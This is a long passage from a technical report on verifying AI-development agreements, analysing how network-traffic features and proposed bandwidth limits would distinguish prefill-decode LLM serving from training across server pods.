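An inspector calculates the direction ratio (bytes sent minus bytes received, divided by their sum) from traffic totals across all of a server's network cards. In the earlier example of Llama 3 70B with 4,096-token prompts, the prefill server receives 16 KB of text per request and sends 1.34 GB of cache, so its ratio is +0.99998. The decode server receives the cache and sends about 50 KB of formatted text, so its ratio is −0.9999. Real ratios are slightly less extreme because the receiving card returns acknowledgments.

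A server in the middle of a training pipeline sends as much as it receives, so its ratio is 0. The first server sends only activations and receives only gradients, and the last server does the opposite. Each has half the pipeline traffic of a middle server but still sends as much as it receives, so its ratio is also 0.

Gradient synchronization often uses ring all-reduce. In this method, each of N participants sends only to its right neighbor and receives only from its left neighbor, according to *Benchmarking Terminology for AI Network Fabrics* (Calabria, Pignataro and colleagues, 2026). Each participant sends a total of 2(N − 1)/N times the size of the gradients. With four servers and 8 GB of gradients, each server sends 12 GB to the right and receives 12 GB from the left, which again gives a ratio of 0.

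The flow records for two neighbors in this ring show 12 GB in one direction and nothing in the other, just like a cache transfer. An inspector therefore has to add up the records for each server as well as for each pair of machines. An inspector who reads only one network card can also mistake the ring for a cache transfer, if the ring's traffic enters a server through one card and leaves through another.

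The ratio also depends on how long the traffic is measured. Suppose Meta had trained Llama 3.1 405B with one unbroken block of layers on each of the 16 servers in a pipeline, and with 16 micro-batches per step. The first server would have sent all 16 activations, 4.3 GB in total, before the first gradient came back. Its pipeline traffic would have had a ratio of +1 early in the step and −1 later. The ratio is close to 0 only over a full step, and measuring several steps is safer because the inspector doesn't know where a step begins. A few minutes would be enough for the training runs discussed so far, whose steps last between 6 and 50 seconds.

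### Who starts the transfer

The prefill machine can push the cache with an RDMA write, or the decode machine can fetch it with an RDMA read by sending a short request and receiving the cache in the response. The data goes from prefill to decode either way, so the ratio of bytes in the two directions is the same.

The first message doesn't reveal the direction either. *fabric-lib* (Licker, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the production system of the search company Perplexity, which uses writes. The decode server first reserves memory and tells the prefill server where to put the cache. An inspector who assumed that the machine sending the first message also sends the data would get the direction wrong, but counting bytes avoids this mistake.

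### Changing partners and fixed partners

Perplexity's scheduler, like Moonshot's, picks a prefill server and a decode server for each request. Any prefill server can send to any decode server, and the operator can add or remove servers while the service runs. A prefill server can therefore send to many decode servers in a short time. If it sends one cache per second, each to a decode server chosen at random from 40, it will reach about 31 of them in a minute.

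Training software usually uses collective operations, in which a fixed group of machines exchanges data. Licker and colleagues explain that the library needs a full list of members in advance, and that all members must follow the same order of operations. The partners therefore stay the same until the job restarts. Meta's run for Llama 3.1 405B used 2,048 servers. If gradients traveled around simple rings, each server exchanged large amounts of data with only four others, two in its pipeline and two in its ring. Interruptions occurred about every three hours, so some of these partners probably changed several times a day as engineers replaced faulty machines.

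In mixture-of-experts training, each server has more partners, because it exchanges tokens with every other server that holds some of the same layer's experts. In a group of 16 servers, each has 15 partners. The group is still fixed and repeats the same exchange at every layer.

Machines used for serving can also keep the same partners from one transfer to the next. Yoon and Yu simulated a scheduler that prefers a decode machine to which an optical connection already exists. It chose the same machine for 92 percent of consecutive requests from coding agents. A rule that treats stable partners as a sign of training would mistake such a service for training, and would do the same with a small service that has only one decode server.

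### Eight servers serving and eight servers training

Suppose a company serves Llama 3.1 70B with four prefill servers (P1 to P4) and four decode servers (D1 to D4). In 69 seconds, each prefill server handles eight prompts of 64K tokens, which keeps it busy a little over half the time. Each prompt produces a 21.5 GB cache. The table shows one possible distribution, in gigabytes.

| From | To D1 | To D2 | To D3 | To D4 | Total sent |
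|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | 64 | 21 | 43 | 43 | 172 |
| P2 | 21 | 64 | 64 | 21 | 172 |
| P3 | 43 | 43 | 0 | 86 | 172 |
| P4 | 64 | 21 | 43 | 43 | 172 |
| Total received | 193 | 150 | 150 | 193 | |

Suppose the company instead trains the same model on eight servers. Servers A1 to A4 each hold the first half of the layers, and B1 to B4 the second half, so there are four copies of the model. If each step processes 4.2 million tokens and the GPUs run at the speed from Meta's training, a step also takes 69 seconds. In each step, every server sends 158 GB around its ring to synchronize gradients, at four bytes per gradient and two per weight. It also exchanges 17 GB in each direction with its pipeline partner.

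| Server | Sends 158 GB to | Receives 158 GB from | Exchanges 17 GB each way with |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | A2 | A4 | B1 |
| A2 | A3 | A1 | B2 |
| A3 | A4 | A2 | B3 |
| A4 | A1 | A3 | B4 |
| B1 | B2 | B4 | A1 |
| B2 | B3 | B1 | A2 |
| B3 | B4 | B2 | A3 |
| B4 | B1 | B3 | A4 |

A training server sends 175 GB and a prefill server 172 GB, so a limit on outgoing bytes can't separate them. The direction ratio can, because it is +1 for the prefill servers, −1 for the decode servers and 0 for all eight training servers. In the next 69 seconds, the training table would stay the same, while the serving table would have different numbers in different cells.

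But this works only if the inspector measures individual servers. Suppose P1, P2, D1 and D2 are in one rack and the other four servers are in another. According to the serving table, the first rack then sends eight caches to the second and receives eight from it, 172 GB each way. Its direction ratio is 0, the same as that of any group of balanced training servers. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's proposed scheme measures the traffic of whole pods, so it could use the direction ratio only if each pod contained only prefill servers or only decode servers.

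### Servers that change roles

*Prefill-as-a-Service* points out that in a cluster with only one type of chip, an operator can switch any machine between prefill and decode as demand changes. A server that spends 40 minutes of an hour on prefill and 20 on decode, with equal traffic per minute, has a ratio of +0.33 for the hour. If it divides the hour evenly, the ratio is 0.

Shorter measurement periods solve this problem. One-minute readings would show 40 values near +1 and 20 near −1, which a training server with steps of a few seconds wouldn't produce. The period must be longer than a training step but shorter than the time a server spends in one role. Chips built for a single phase don't have this problem, because they can't change roles.

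### Cache that flows back to prefill

To process a coding agent's turn, the prefill server needs the stored cache of the earlier context. If this cache is in a shared store on the same network, the prefill server receives it and then sends it to the decode server. With the median context from SyFI's trace, it would receive the cache for 65,600 tokens and send the cache for 66,700, so its ratio would be +0.008. The direction ratio can't be used to distinguish this server from a training server, even though it does only prefill.

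In clusters with separate network cards for storage, this incoming cache wouldn't pass through the GPU cards, so their ratio would be +1 again. But *DualPath* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper from DeepSeek and two Chinese universities, found that this design overloads the storage cards of prefill servers while leaving those of decode servers mostly idle.

DualPath uses the idle cards. For some requests, the decode server reads the stored cache and passes it to the prefill server over the GPU network, one layer at a time. The prefill server computes the new tokens and returns only their cache, because the decode server already has the rest. The scheduler chooses the route for each request based on which server has the shorter queue for reading from storage.

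In Wu and colleagues' longest agent trace, the average context is 32,721 tokens, of which 429 are new. The table shows how much cache, measured in tokens, a prefill server sends and receives over the GPU network per request.

| How the stored cache is read | Prefill server sends | Prefill server receives | Direction ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All through prefill servers | 32,721 | 0 | +1 |
| All through decode servers | 429 | 32,292 | −0.97 |
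| Half through each | 16,575 | 16,146 | +0.01 |
| One third prefill, two thirds decode | 11,193 | 21,528 | −0.32 |

The last row shows what to expect from the two prefill and four decode servers in their main tests with DeepSeek-V3.2 if all six read from storage at the same rate. The prefill servers would then receive more than they send, the opposite of what the simple rule predicts. This system ran up to 1.87 times as fast as DeepSeek's unmodified software on batches of agent tasks, so operators have good reason to use something similar.

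DeepSeek also uses the network card to copy data between a GPU and its server's memory. These copies never reach a switch, but the card's counters might include them, so an inspector should compare the card's totals with the switch's before calculating a ratio.

### Two-way traffic on the same cards

Serving software that spreads a model's experts or splits its layers across servers creates two-way traffic on the cards that send the cache. Suppose a model has 116 expert exchanges per forward pass, like DeepSeek-V3, and a token's vector goes to just one other server at each expert layer and then comes back. With 7,168 two-byte numbers per vector, a prefill server sends about 1.7 megabytes per token for the experts and receives the same amount. It sends only about 70 kilobytes more per token for the cache, so the ratio is +0.02.

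The difference between bytes sent and received is more useful here, because balanced traffic cancels out. For a prefill server in LMSYS's DeepSeek deployment, it would equal the cache rate of 3.7 gigabytes per second. For a training server, it is near zero. The difference is only an approximate measure of the cache, because some software sends tokens to the experts at one byte per number and returns the results at two. A server with popular experts then sends more than it receives even without any cache transfer. The difference doesn't help with a shared store or DualPath, where most of the cache goes both ways.

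Some networks already separate cache transfers from the exchanges within the model. Wu and colleagues assign the exchanges to a high-priority virtual lane, with about 99 percent of the bandwidth reserved for it, and the cache transfers to a low-priority lane. If the switches count each lane separately, an inspector can calculate the ratio for the cache lane alone. However, the operator assigns traffic to the lanes and could put gradients in the cache lane.

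### Pipelines without gradients

An operator can also serve a large model as a pipeline of several servers, in which activations go forward but no gradients come back. If four servers run both prefill and decode for Llama 3.1 405B, the first has a ratio of nearly +1, the last is at nearly −1, and the middle two are at 0. The middle servers receive one activation per token and send one on, so they are as balanced as training servers.

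In a training pipeline, neighboring servers send each other equal amounts of data, while in disaggregated inference all the bulk data between two neighbors goes one way. Bulk data also goes one way between neighbors in a ring, so the inspector has to check whether the one-way links form a closed loop or an open chain.

With prefill–decode disaggregation, each of the four servers also sends the decode side the cache for its quarter of the layers, which is 126 KiB per token. The first three still send 32 KiB of activations per token to the next prefill server. The ratio is +1 for the first server, +0.66 for the two in the middle and +0.59 for the last. All four clearly send more than they receive, but a rule that identified inference by a ratio above +0.9 would miss three of them.

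### Model loading and checkpoints

Loading a model's weights can also produce one-way bulk traffic. A server loads them from storage or from another server when it starts. For Llama 3.1 70B at two bytes per number, the weights are about 140 GB, as much as six or seven caches for 64K-token prompts. The receiving server has a ratio near −1 and looks like a decode server. This happens when an operator adds or restarts servers, so it is a problem mainly for short measurements. Training servers also load weights when a job resumes from a checkpoint.

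Saving a checkpoint sends data the other way. In Meta's run, checkpoints were so small compared with the other traffic that a server's ratio would have stayed below +0.01 even in the minute it saved one.

Small training jobs can have larger checkpoints relative to their other traffic. In *FlashNext-RL*, Yao and He (2026) trained a model with 125 billion parameters on a single server at the data company Snowflake. The software saved a full 923 GB checkpoint every 15 steps, or about every five and a half hours. Writing each one to the server's own disk took about 70 seconds and created no network traffic. Sending it to a storage server in the same time would require about 105 Gbps in one direction, more than any of Moonshot's measured cache rates.

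### New weights in reinforcement learning

Yao and He's server was the training server in a reinforcement learning system. Three other servers ran the current version of the model on software engineering tasks and recorded its attempts (rollouts). The training server used about a thousand rollouts to update the weights, sent the new weights to the three inference servers, and started again.

Each update was about 260 GB, and the broadcast took an average of 18.6 seconds. A full iteration took 22.4 minutes. In return, the training server received the rollouts and about 37 GB of data on which experts each token had used. All eight training GPUs were in one server, so no gradients crossed the network. If one copy of the weights left the training server and the inference servers passed it on, the direction ratio was about +0.75. With a separate copy for each inference server, it was about +0.91.

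This training server's direction ratio is nearly that of a prefill server. If it sent one copy of the weights, its average rate was about 1.5 Gbps, almost the same as for prefill of Ring-2.5-1T with 128K-token prompts. The broadcast also resembles layer-wise streaming, because the software sends the weights layer by layer, in pieces of up to 1 GiB. *WeightBridge* (2026) likewise splits an update into rounds, which by default fit into a 4 GiB buffer for each inference worker.

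Larger training systems are easier to recognize. Licker and colleagues sent the roughly one trillion weights of Kimi K2 from 256 training GPUs to 128 inference GPUs in about 1.2 seconds. The inference GPUs held four copies at one byte per weight, so the transfer totaled roughly 4 terabytes, or 125 GB from each training server. But the training servers also had to exchange weights and gradients with one another. Each group of 16 servers shared one half of the model. If every server collected its half once per step and returned gradients once, it moved at least 1.9 terabytes in each direction. The weight update would then have raised each server's ratio to no more than about +0.03.

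How the software distributes the weights affects which servers appear one-sided. With a broadcast, a single training server sends everything, so an inspector would see one strongly one-sided training server. With direct transfers, the inspector would see many slightly one-sided ones, because many training servers each write the parts that particular inference servers need. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a training framework, supports both methods and uses broadcast by default, because direct transfers help only when training and inference each use more than one server.

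The transfer software doesn't help distinguish these flows from cache transfers. Zhang's slides show Mooncake's transfer engine in use for prefill–decode disaggregation, model loading and reinforcement learning. Perplexity's library handles both cache transfers and weight updates.

| One-way flow | From | To | Size | How often |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KV cache, Llama 3.1 70B, 64K tokens | Prefill server | One decode server | 21.5 GB | Once per request |
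| Model loading, Llama 3.1 70B | Storage or another server | New server | 140 GB | At each start |
| Checkpoint, Yao and He | Training server | Its own disk | 923 GB | Every 5.6 hours |
| New weights, Yao and He | Training server | Three inference servers | 260 GB | Every 22 minutes |
| New weights, Kimi K2 | 32 training servers | 16 inference servers | About 4 TB | Once per training step |

Weight updates do have recognizable features. Every update has the same size and goes to the same servers, whereas caches vary in size and each goes to one decode server. Licker and colleagues' system also fixes in advance which GPU sends which weights to which other GPU, and in what order. Updates interrupt the inference servers' normal work too. Yao and He's system pauses generation while the weights arrive, and the system in *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) clears all KV caches at each update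 to avoid mixing caches from different versions of the model.

The inference servers in such a system are harder to classify because they generate rollouts by ordinary inference. They can use prefill–decode disaggregation with real cache transfers, and Wu and colleagues took their agent traces from DeepSeek's own reinforcement learning. One-way cache traffic therefore doesn't rule out that the cluster is training a model. An inspector would also have to look for regular deliveries of new weights. A commercial service loads a new model when the operator releases one, perhaps every few weeks, but Yao and He's inference servers received new weights about 64 times a day.

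## What a bandwidth limit does to disaggregated serving

With a bandwidth limit, a verifier only has to compare each pod's traffic with one number. The published proposals set the limit low enough to make ordinary training impractically slow, but none of them allows for KV caches that travel between pods.

### Where the proposed numbers come from

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from AI, calculates a bandwidth limit for pods of 128 H100 GPUs, the number that held one copy of Llama 3.1 405B in Meta's training run. If each pod exchanges two-byte gradients once per 6.2-second step, it sends and receives 131 gigabytes per second. For inference, MIRI counts the prompt text, so a pod that prefills 40,000 tokens per second, at 17 bits per token, takes in 85 kilobytes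 per second. Training thus needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as inference, and MIRI suggests a limit of 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) per second in each direction.

Processing the same 40,000 tokens each second also produces 20.6 gigabytes of KV cache. If decode runs in another pod, the gap between training and serving shrinks from a factor of 1.5 million to a factor of about six.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea in 2026, in a project supervised by a member of MIRI's Technical Governance Team. When they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and a small mixture-of-experts model across their two test servers, the traffic averaged 2 to 3 gigabytes per second. Text inference averaged about 10 kilobytes per second. Image generation peaked at around 700 kilobytes per second, and video generation needed less because each video takes a long time to compute.

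They propose a limit of 1 megabyte per second and an alert when traffic exceeds 2 gigabytes in an hour. For steady traffic the alert is the stricter rule, since 2 gigabytes an hour is 0.56 megabytes per second. They did not test cache transfers. Their protocol does let an operator negotiate a higher threshold by showing that its inference needs unusually heavy communication.

Lucid Computing proposes a much higher limit of 1 Gbps in each direction, averaged over a minute, for each pod of 72 GPUs (one NVIDIA GB200 rack). A router assigns every request to a random pod, and pods can't contact one another directly. The aim is to prevent the training of models about ten times larger than today's largest. Lucid estimates that under this design, such a training run would need at least 350 times as many GPUs or 350 times as much time. The company has not yet built the design or had anyone try to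 defeat it, and the estimates come from the design's AI-generated appendix.

Lucid's limit covers only requests and responses. The appendix assumes a busy rack prefills 450,000 tokens per second, which is about 1.8 megabytes of text, or 5 to 6 with formatting and retries. Prompts full of images could bring this to 60 megabytes per second. The limit of 125 megabytes per second is about twice that. According to the appendix, no other traffic between pods is needed, because one rack can hold a model with 6 trillion parameters and have about 7 terabytes of memory left for caches and other working data.

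### Cache transfers under the 1-megabyte limit

The table applies Sarbakysh and Moskvin's thresholds to prefill servers with eight GPUs. The rates for the first five models are Moonshot's measurements in *Prefill-as-a-Service*, and the rate for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash is the rough estimate from earlier.

| Server's work | Data sent per second | Multiple of the limit | Time until the 2 GB alert |
|---|---|---|---|
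| Prefill, MiniMax-M2.5, 32K tokens | 7.5 GB | 7,500 | 0.3 s |
| Prefill, Qwen3-235B, 32K tokens | 4.2 GB | 4,200 | 0.5 s |
| Prefill, Qwen3.5-397B, 32K tokens | 1.0 GB | 1,000 | 2 s |
| Prefill, Ring-2.5-1T, 32K tokens | 320 MB | 320 | 6 s |
| Prefill, MiMo-V2-Flash, 1K tokens | 103 MB | 100 | 20 s |
| Prefill, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 47 MB | 47 | 43 s |
| Training in the prototype | 2–3 GB | 2,000–3,000 | 0.7–1 s |

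MiniMax-M2.5's prefill server would trigger the alert sooner than the training runs the alert is meant to catch. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the prototype's servers had only two older GPUs each. But the limit is the same for all hardware, and every prefill server in the table exceeds it. Even the two-bit compression that *SmartGen* mentions would leave MiniMax-M2.5 at more than 900 times the limit.

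A single request can set off the alert. Llama 3.1 70B produces a 21.5-gigabyte cache for a 64K-token prompt, which is nearly 11 times the hourly allowance. If the limit is a hard cap, sending this cache takes six hours. The lightest service considered so far is a chat service that uses DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, handles six requests per second and sends only new text. Even this service would set off the alert after about seven minutes.

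The alert also wouldn't show which job caused the traffic. *SAKURAONE* (2026), a study of a cluster on which one organization develops language models, measured traffic between one pod's switches and its servers that varied from about 255 to 627 gigabytes per second within a few seconds. The counters combined the traffic of all jobs in the pod, so the study could not tell how much came from the job it was examining. A verifier with the same counters would have to investigate every alert, and a disaggregated service would produce one every hour.

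Model loading also needs more bandwidth than the limit allows. MIRI calculates that loading Llama 3.1 405B at 125 kilobytes per second would take about 75 days. It therefore suggests a physical switch that occasionally allows full bandwidth, perhaps once every 48 hours. Sarbakysh and Moskvin consider similar exceptions for infrequent bursts. Neither approach helps with KV-cache transfers, because a cache has to move within seconds for every request.

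### Cache transfers under the 1-gigabit limit

A 72-GPU pod has room for nine prefill instances of eight GPUs each. With MiniMax-M2.5 and 32K-token prompts, they would send about 540 Gbps, or 540 times Lucid's limit. With the four hybrid models, they would send 23 to 74 Gbps. These rates are for H200s, and the faster GPUs in Lucid's pod would raise them.

At the appendix's prefill rate of 450,000 tokens per second, any model's cache fits under the limit only if it takes up less than 278 bytes per token. DeepSeek-R1's cache takes up about 70,000 bytes per token. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has the smallest cache considered so far, at 890 bytes per token, and would still exceed the limit by a factor of about three.

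A pod that is mostly idle could stay below the bandwidth limit. The chat service with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash would send 12 megabytes of cache per second if it transferred every prompt's whole cache, a tenth of what the limit allows. With DeepSeek-R1, the same service would send nearly eight times what the limit allows.

In Lucid's design, a prefill pod couldn't send even a small cache to the particular pod that will run decode, because pods receive only what the router gives them and the router picks pods at random. Raising the bandwidth limit alone would therefore not make disaggregation between pods possible.

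### Keeping prefill and decode in one pod

The best reply to these calculations is that if prefill and decode run in the same pod, the cache never has to cross the bandwidth-limited connection. Only text enters and leaves the pod, as the proposals assume. A 72-GPU rack is well suited to this. Ganjihal calculates that 100 requests per second to Llama 3 70B, with an average cache of 2.6 gigabytes, produce 260 gigabytes of cache traffic per second. One NVLink connection at 450 gigabytes per second could carry this traffic.

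The inspector has to draw the pod's boundary carefully, because in some Kubernetes setups the cache goes out to a leaf switch and back. Either the pod has to include that switch, or the operator has to keep the transfer on NVLink.

DeepSeek-V3's 352-GPU deployment would fill nearly three of MIRI's pods or five of Lucid's. The later deployment, with 144 GPUs for decode and 32 for prefill, wouldn't fit in either kind of pod. LMSYS's 96 GPUs would fit in one of MIRI's pods but not in one of Lucid's.

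An operator can build a larger pod out of several racks if the racks are close enough to share an RDMA network. Larger fast networks are also coming. According to *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (2026), electrical links keep scale-up networks to about 72 to 144 GPUs, while optical links could join more than 1,152. *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics* (2025) notes that Huawei has already announced an optical scale-up network with 384 accelerators.

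But a larger pod also makes training inside it faster. Training Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. At the training speed Lucid's appendix assumes for one rack, a 72-GPU pod would need about four years for this, a pod of 352 equally fast GPUs ten months, and one with 1,152 about three months. Sarbakysh and Moskvin list training inside a pod as a drawback of their method, and Lucid makes no claim about models that fit in one pod. The agreement would therefore have to set a maximum pod size, and a pod large enough for DeepSeek's way of serving would already allow a lot of training.

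**Fixed proportions of hardware.** *Analytical Power-Aware Provisioning for Prefill-Decode Disaggregated AI Inference* (2026) models the capacity of each phase as the number of machines assigned to it multiplied by what one machine can handle. The phase with less capacity limits the service. Zhong and colleagues measured 5.6 requests per second for a prefill GPU and 10 for a decode GPU. At those rates, the best split of 72 GPUs is 46 for prefill and 26 for decode, which gives about 258 requests per second.

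Suppose prompts then become twice as long and each prefill GPU handles half as many. The pod serves only 129 requests per second, and half its decode capacity is idle. If all the GPUs are the same, the operator can raise throughput to 157 requests per second by moving ten decode GPUs to prefill, but throughput stays at 129 if the two phases use different chips. Without the bandwidth limit, the surplus decode chips could serve prefill machines anywhere in the data center.

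This makes specialized prefill chips such as NVIDIA's Rubin CPX harder to use. *Prefill-as-a-Service* says that putting different kinds of chips on one RDMA network generally takes custom engineering, and that the demand for prefill and decode changes continuously. An operator would have to choose the ratio of prefill to decode chips when building the pod and then accept some idle hardware. For pods with only one kind of GPU, the disadvantage is probably small.

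A request can't use a prefix cache held in another pod. Under a simple bandwidth limit, the operator can mostly avoid this problem by sending each session back to the same pod, but Lucid's random router prevents the operator from doing so. According to the appendix, every request must bring its whole context as text, and the resent text counts as additional prefill.

The limit would hurt coding agents most. Lucid requires tools such as web searches and test programs to run outside the pod, so each tool result comes back as a new request to a random pod. With at least 100 pods behind a router, as the appendix assumes, the chance that the request reaches the same pod as before is at most 1 percent. The median agent step in SyFI's trace has 66,700 tokens of context, of which 1,100 are new. At 450,000 tokens per second, a rack could prefill about 7 such steps per second if it had to process the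 whole context, or up to 400 if it still had the old cache. The second number would be lower in practice because the new tokens still have to be compared with all the old ones.

A shared store outside the pods wouldn't help Llama 3.1 70B, since fetching the 22-gigabyte cache at 1 Gbps takes nearly three minutes. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's cache is only 59 megabytes and would arrive in half a second, but the limit would allow the whole rack only about two such transfers per second. Lucid says the effect of random routing on performance needs more research. Random routing may well be the design's biggest drawback for an operator whose customers mainly use agents.

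Moonshot's plan in *Prefill-as-a-Service* runs prefill in another data center and needs 13 Gbps between the sites. Lucid's limit would allow 32 GPUs about 0.44 Gbps, roughly a thirtieth of that. Moonshot calculates that the remote site gives 54 percent more throughput than a cluster of 96 cheaper GPUs, but only about 15 percent more at equal cost. The 15 percent figure is the better estimate of the throughput a limit would take away.

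A bandwidth limit would make less difference to models with larger caches. *When Does Distributed AI Inference Need More Wide-Area Bandwidth?* (2026) puts conventional long-distance capacity at 1 to 10 Gbps for every eight GPUs. MiniMax-M2.5 needs 60 Gbps, so its operator couldn't use remote prefill at full speed on such links even without a limit.

Keeping prefill and decode in the same pod is reasonable for a service that fits in one rack of identical GPUs. It is much harder for operators with large decode units, mixed chips or many agent sessions. They could also stop separating the two phases, but in Zhong and colleagues' test this roughly halved the number of requests each GPU could handle.

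### Raising the limit

An operator that uses the negotiation Sarbakysh and Moskvin provide for would have to ask for enough bandwidth to send its caches. The table shows how much such limits would slow ordinary training, assuming that each server gets an equal share of its pod's limit and that the gradient exchange runs in parallel with computation. Without a limit, training Llama 3.1 405B needs 65 Gbps per server by MIRI's calculation, and training the 60-trillion-parameter model in Lucid's appendix needs about 320 Gbps.

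| Limit | Gbps per eight-GPU server | Llama training takes longer by a factor of | 60-trillion-parameter model takes longer by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 0.008 | 8,200 | 40,000 |
| Lucid Computing | 0.11 | 590 | 2,900 |
| Enough for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.37 | 180 | 860 |
| Enough for Moonshot's internal model | 3.2 | 21 | 100 |
| Enough for Qwen3.5-397B | 8.3 | 8 | 39 |
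| Enough for Qwen3-235B | 33 | 2 | 10 |
| Enough for MiniMax-M2.5 | 60 | 1.1 | 5 |

MIRI gives a hundredfold slowdown as an example of what a limit should achieve, as do Sarbakysh and Moskvin. A limit high enough for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's caches would slow both training runs by at least that much. A limit high enough for the caches of Moonshot's hybrid model would do so only for the very large run, and one high enough for MiniMax-M2.5's would let Llama's training continue at almost full speed.

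Meta used four-byte gradients for Llama and exchanged about three times as much data as MIRI assumes, so in that respect the factors understate how much its actual run would have slowed down. But some runs need less bandwidth. A.X K1's gradients took 18 to 40 Gbps per server, so a 60 Gbps limit wouldn't slow them at all. Low-communication training narrows the margin further in every row.

The limits in the table also leave no room for traffic peaks. The 229 Gbps per GPU for coding-agent sessions that change decode machines is more than three times what MIRI's calculation gives for a whole training server. A limit high enough never to delay these transfers would not restrict Llama's training.

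Raising the limit therefore makes sense only for models with very small caches. The verifier would also need to know which model the operator runs and check that the operator doesn't keep the higher limit after switching to a model that doesn't need it.

### A separate limit for each direction

A prefill pod needs high bandwidth only for sending. If the verifier lets each prefill server send 60 Gbps but receive only 1 megabyte per second, MiniMax-M2.5's caches can still leave the pod and prompts can still enter. Even LMSYS's 52,300 tokens per second is only about 0.2 megabytes of text per second. A decode pod would have the opposite limits.

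Gradient synchronization needs both directions equally, so the lower of the two limits determines its speed. Llama's training would take about 8,200 times as long, the same as with a 1-megabyte limit in both directions. Of the options that let caches pass between pods, this one restricts ordinary training the most.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends setting separate limits for input and output, based on what the operator says a pod is doing. It also suggests a stricter version in which data can flow only one way through a chain of chips, so gradients cannot come back. MIRI expects this to require custom network equipment and considers it unclear how easily an operator could deceive the check.

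Separate limits on incoming and outgoing traffic would be useful even when prefill and decode share a pod. Lucid's appendix allows 125 MB/s in each direction but estimates that responses need at most 10 MB/s. Lowering the outgoing limit to 20 MB/s would slow gradient synchronization by another factor of about six without harming the service.

When a prefill server pushes a cache, the acknowledgments travel in the closed direction. In the worst case, with one 64-byte acknowledgment for each 4-kilobyte packet, a MiniMax-M2.5 server would receive about 117 megabytes of acknowledgments per second, far above the limit. Network cards can acknowledge many packets at once, and a pull transfer mostly avoids the problem because the data is the reply. Without either of these, the equipment would have to recognize acknowledgments and count them separately. If the verifier instead raised the limit to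 117 megabytes per second, Llama's training would take only about 70 times as long.

The limits also restrict where the operator can keep stored caches. A shared store of old agent contexts would have to be inside the prefill pod, and DualPath's transfers from decode to prefill servers would be impossible. Decode pods also couldn't return the cache for the answers they generate. The prefill pod would have to recompute it for the next turn, which usually takes little work because answers are much shorter than the context.

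A machine could no longer switch from prefill to decode without the verifier's agreement, because the two roles need opposite limits. Moonshot's scheduler reassigns machines only when demand shifts over longer periods, and a physical switch with a log of its position could probably handle those changes. An operator who reassigns machines every few minutes would no longer be able to do so.

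## Whether a traffic classifier would confuse serving with training

A bandwidth limit, which Cankaya and colleagues describe as "workload-classifying", classifies servers only by their traffic volume. An inspector can also use the traffic's direction and regularity, and which machines each server communicates with. Each of these signals fails for some workloads, so the inspector has to combine them and should give no verdict when they conflict.

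### A procedure for one server

1. Fix the boundary and the time window. The inspector measures each server separately and adds up all its GPU network cards, because a rack with both prefill and decode servers can look balanced. The inspector takes one-second readings for a day and divides them into ten-minute windows, which hold several training steps but are usually shorter than the time a server spends in one role.

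2. Set start-up loading aside. The first large transfer into a server that has just started is normally the model's weights, so the inspector leaves it out. Later transfers of the same size stay in the data, because repeated deliveries of weights suggest reinforcement learning.

3. Calculate four features. Volume is the average rate at which the server sends data, and the direction ratio is the same as before. For regularity, the inspector shifts the day's readings by some interval and correlates them with the original readings. A training run gives a high correlation at the length of its step, and again at twice and three times that length. For partner stability, the inspector works out what share of the server's bytes went to each partner in one window and how far those shares overlap with the next window's. An overlap of 1 means that nothing changed.

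4. Decide. A ratio beyond +0.9 or −0.9, no repeating cycle and an overlap below 0.95 indicate serving. A ratio within 0.05 of zero, a clear cycle and an overlap above 0.95 indicate training.

5. In all other cases, ask for more evidence. The operator can hand over the serving software's log of transfers, which the inspector compares with the switches' flow records. The inspector can also repeat the declared computation for a random slice of captured traffic, or measure the GPUs themselves.

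The thresholds are only a starting point, since nobody has tested them on real traffic. Volume has no threshold because no single value separates serving from training.

### Five workloads

Two of the cases come from the earlier comparison of eight servers. In one, Llama 3.1 70B answers 64K-token prompts with four prefill and four decode servers. In the other, the same model trains as four copies, each split into two pipeline stages. For data-parallel training without a pipeline, each of the eight servers is assumed to have enough memory for a complete copy of the model. With the same batch and speed, each server sends 371 GB per step to synchronize gradients. The hybrid case is Moonshot's internal model with 32K-token prompts, on prefill servers that are busy just over half the time, as in the dense case. For reinforcement learning, the table shows the training server in Yao and He's system,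 which sends new weights to three inference servers.

| Workload | Average sent per server | Direction ratio | Repeating cycle | Partner overlap | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense serving, prefill server | 20 Gbps | +1 | None | About 0.9 | Serving |
| Hybrid serving, prefill server | 1.7 Gbps | +1 | None | About 0.9 | Serving |
| Pipeline training | 20 Gbps | 0 | 69 seconds | 1 | Training |
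| Data-parallel training | 43 Gbps | 0 | 69 seconds | 1 | Training |
| Reinforcement learning, training server | 1.5 or 4.6 Gbps | +0.75 or +0.91 | About 22 minutes | 1 | More evidence |

In the last row, the lower values are for sending one copy of the weights and the higher ones for sending three.

Partner stability is a weaker feature than it appears, because it is useful mainly for large services. In the dense case, a prefill server sends about 70 caches in ten minutes. With only four decode servers to choose from, it sends close to a quarter of them to each server in every window, so the shares barely change. With 40 decode servers, the overlap between windows would fall to about 0.6.

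The next table compares the workloads in pairs.

| Pair | What separates them | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| Dense serving and pipeline training | Direction, regularity | Volume (20 Gbps in both), partners in a small service |
| Dense serving and data-parallel training | Direction, regularity | Volume (a fully busy prefill server sends 37 Gbps), partners in a small service |
| Dense serving and reinforcement learning | Equal bursts over several hours | Direction, volume if the service is quiet |
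| Hybrid serving and pipeline training | Direction, regularity | Volume if training runs for two hours a day |
| Hybrid serving and data-parallel training | Direction, regularity | Volume if training runs for one hour a day |
| Hybrid serving and reinforcement learning | Equal bursts over several hours | Direction, volume |
| Dense and hybrid serving | Volume | Direction, regularity, partners |
| Pipeline and data-parallel training | Number of partners, flow sizes | Direction, regularity |
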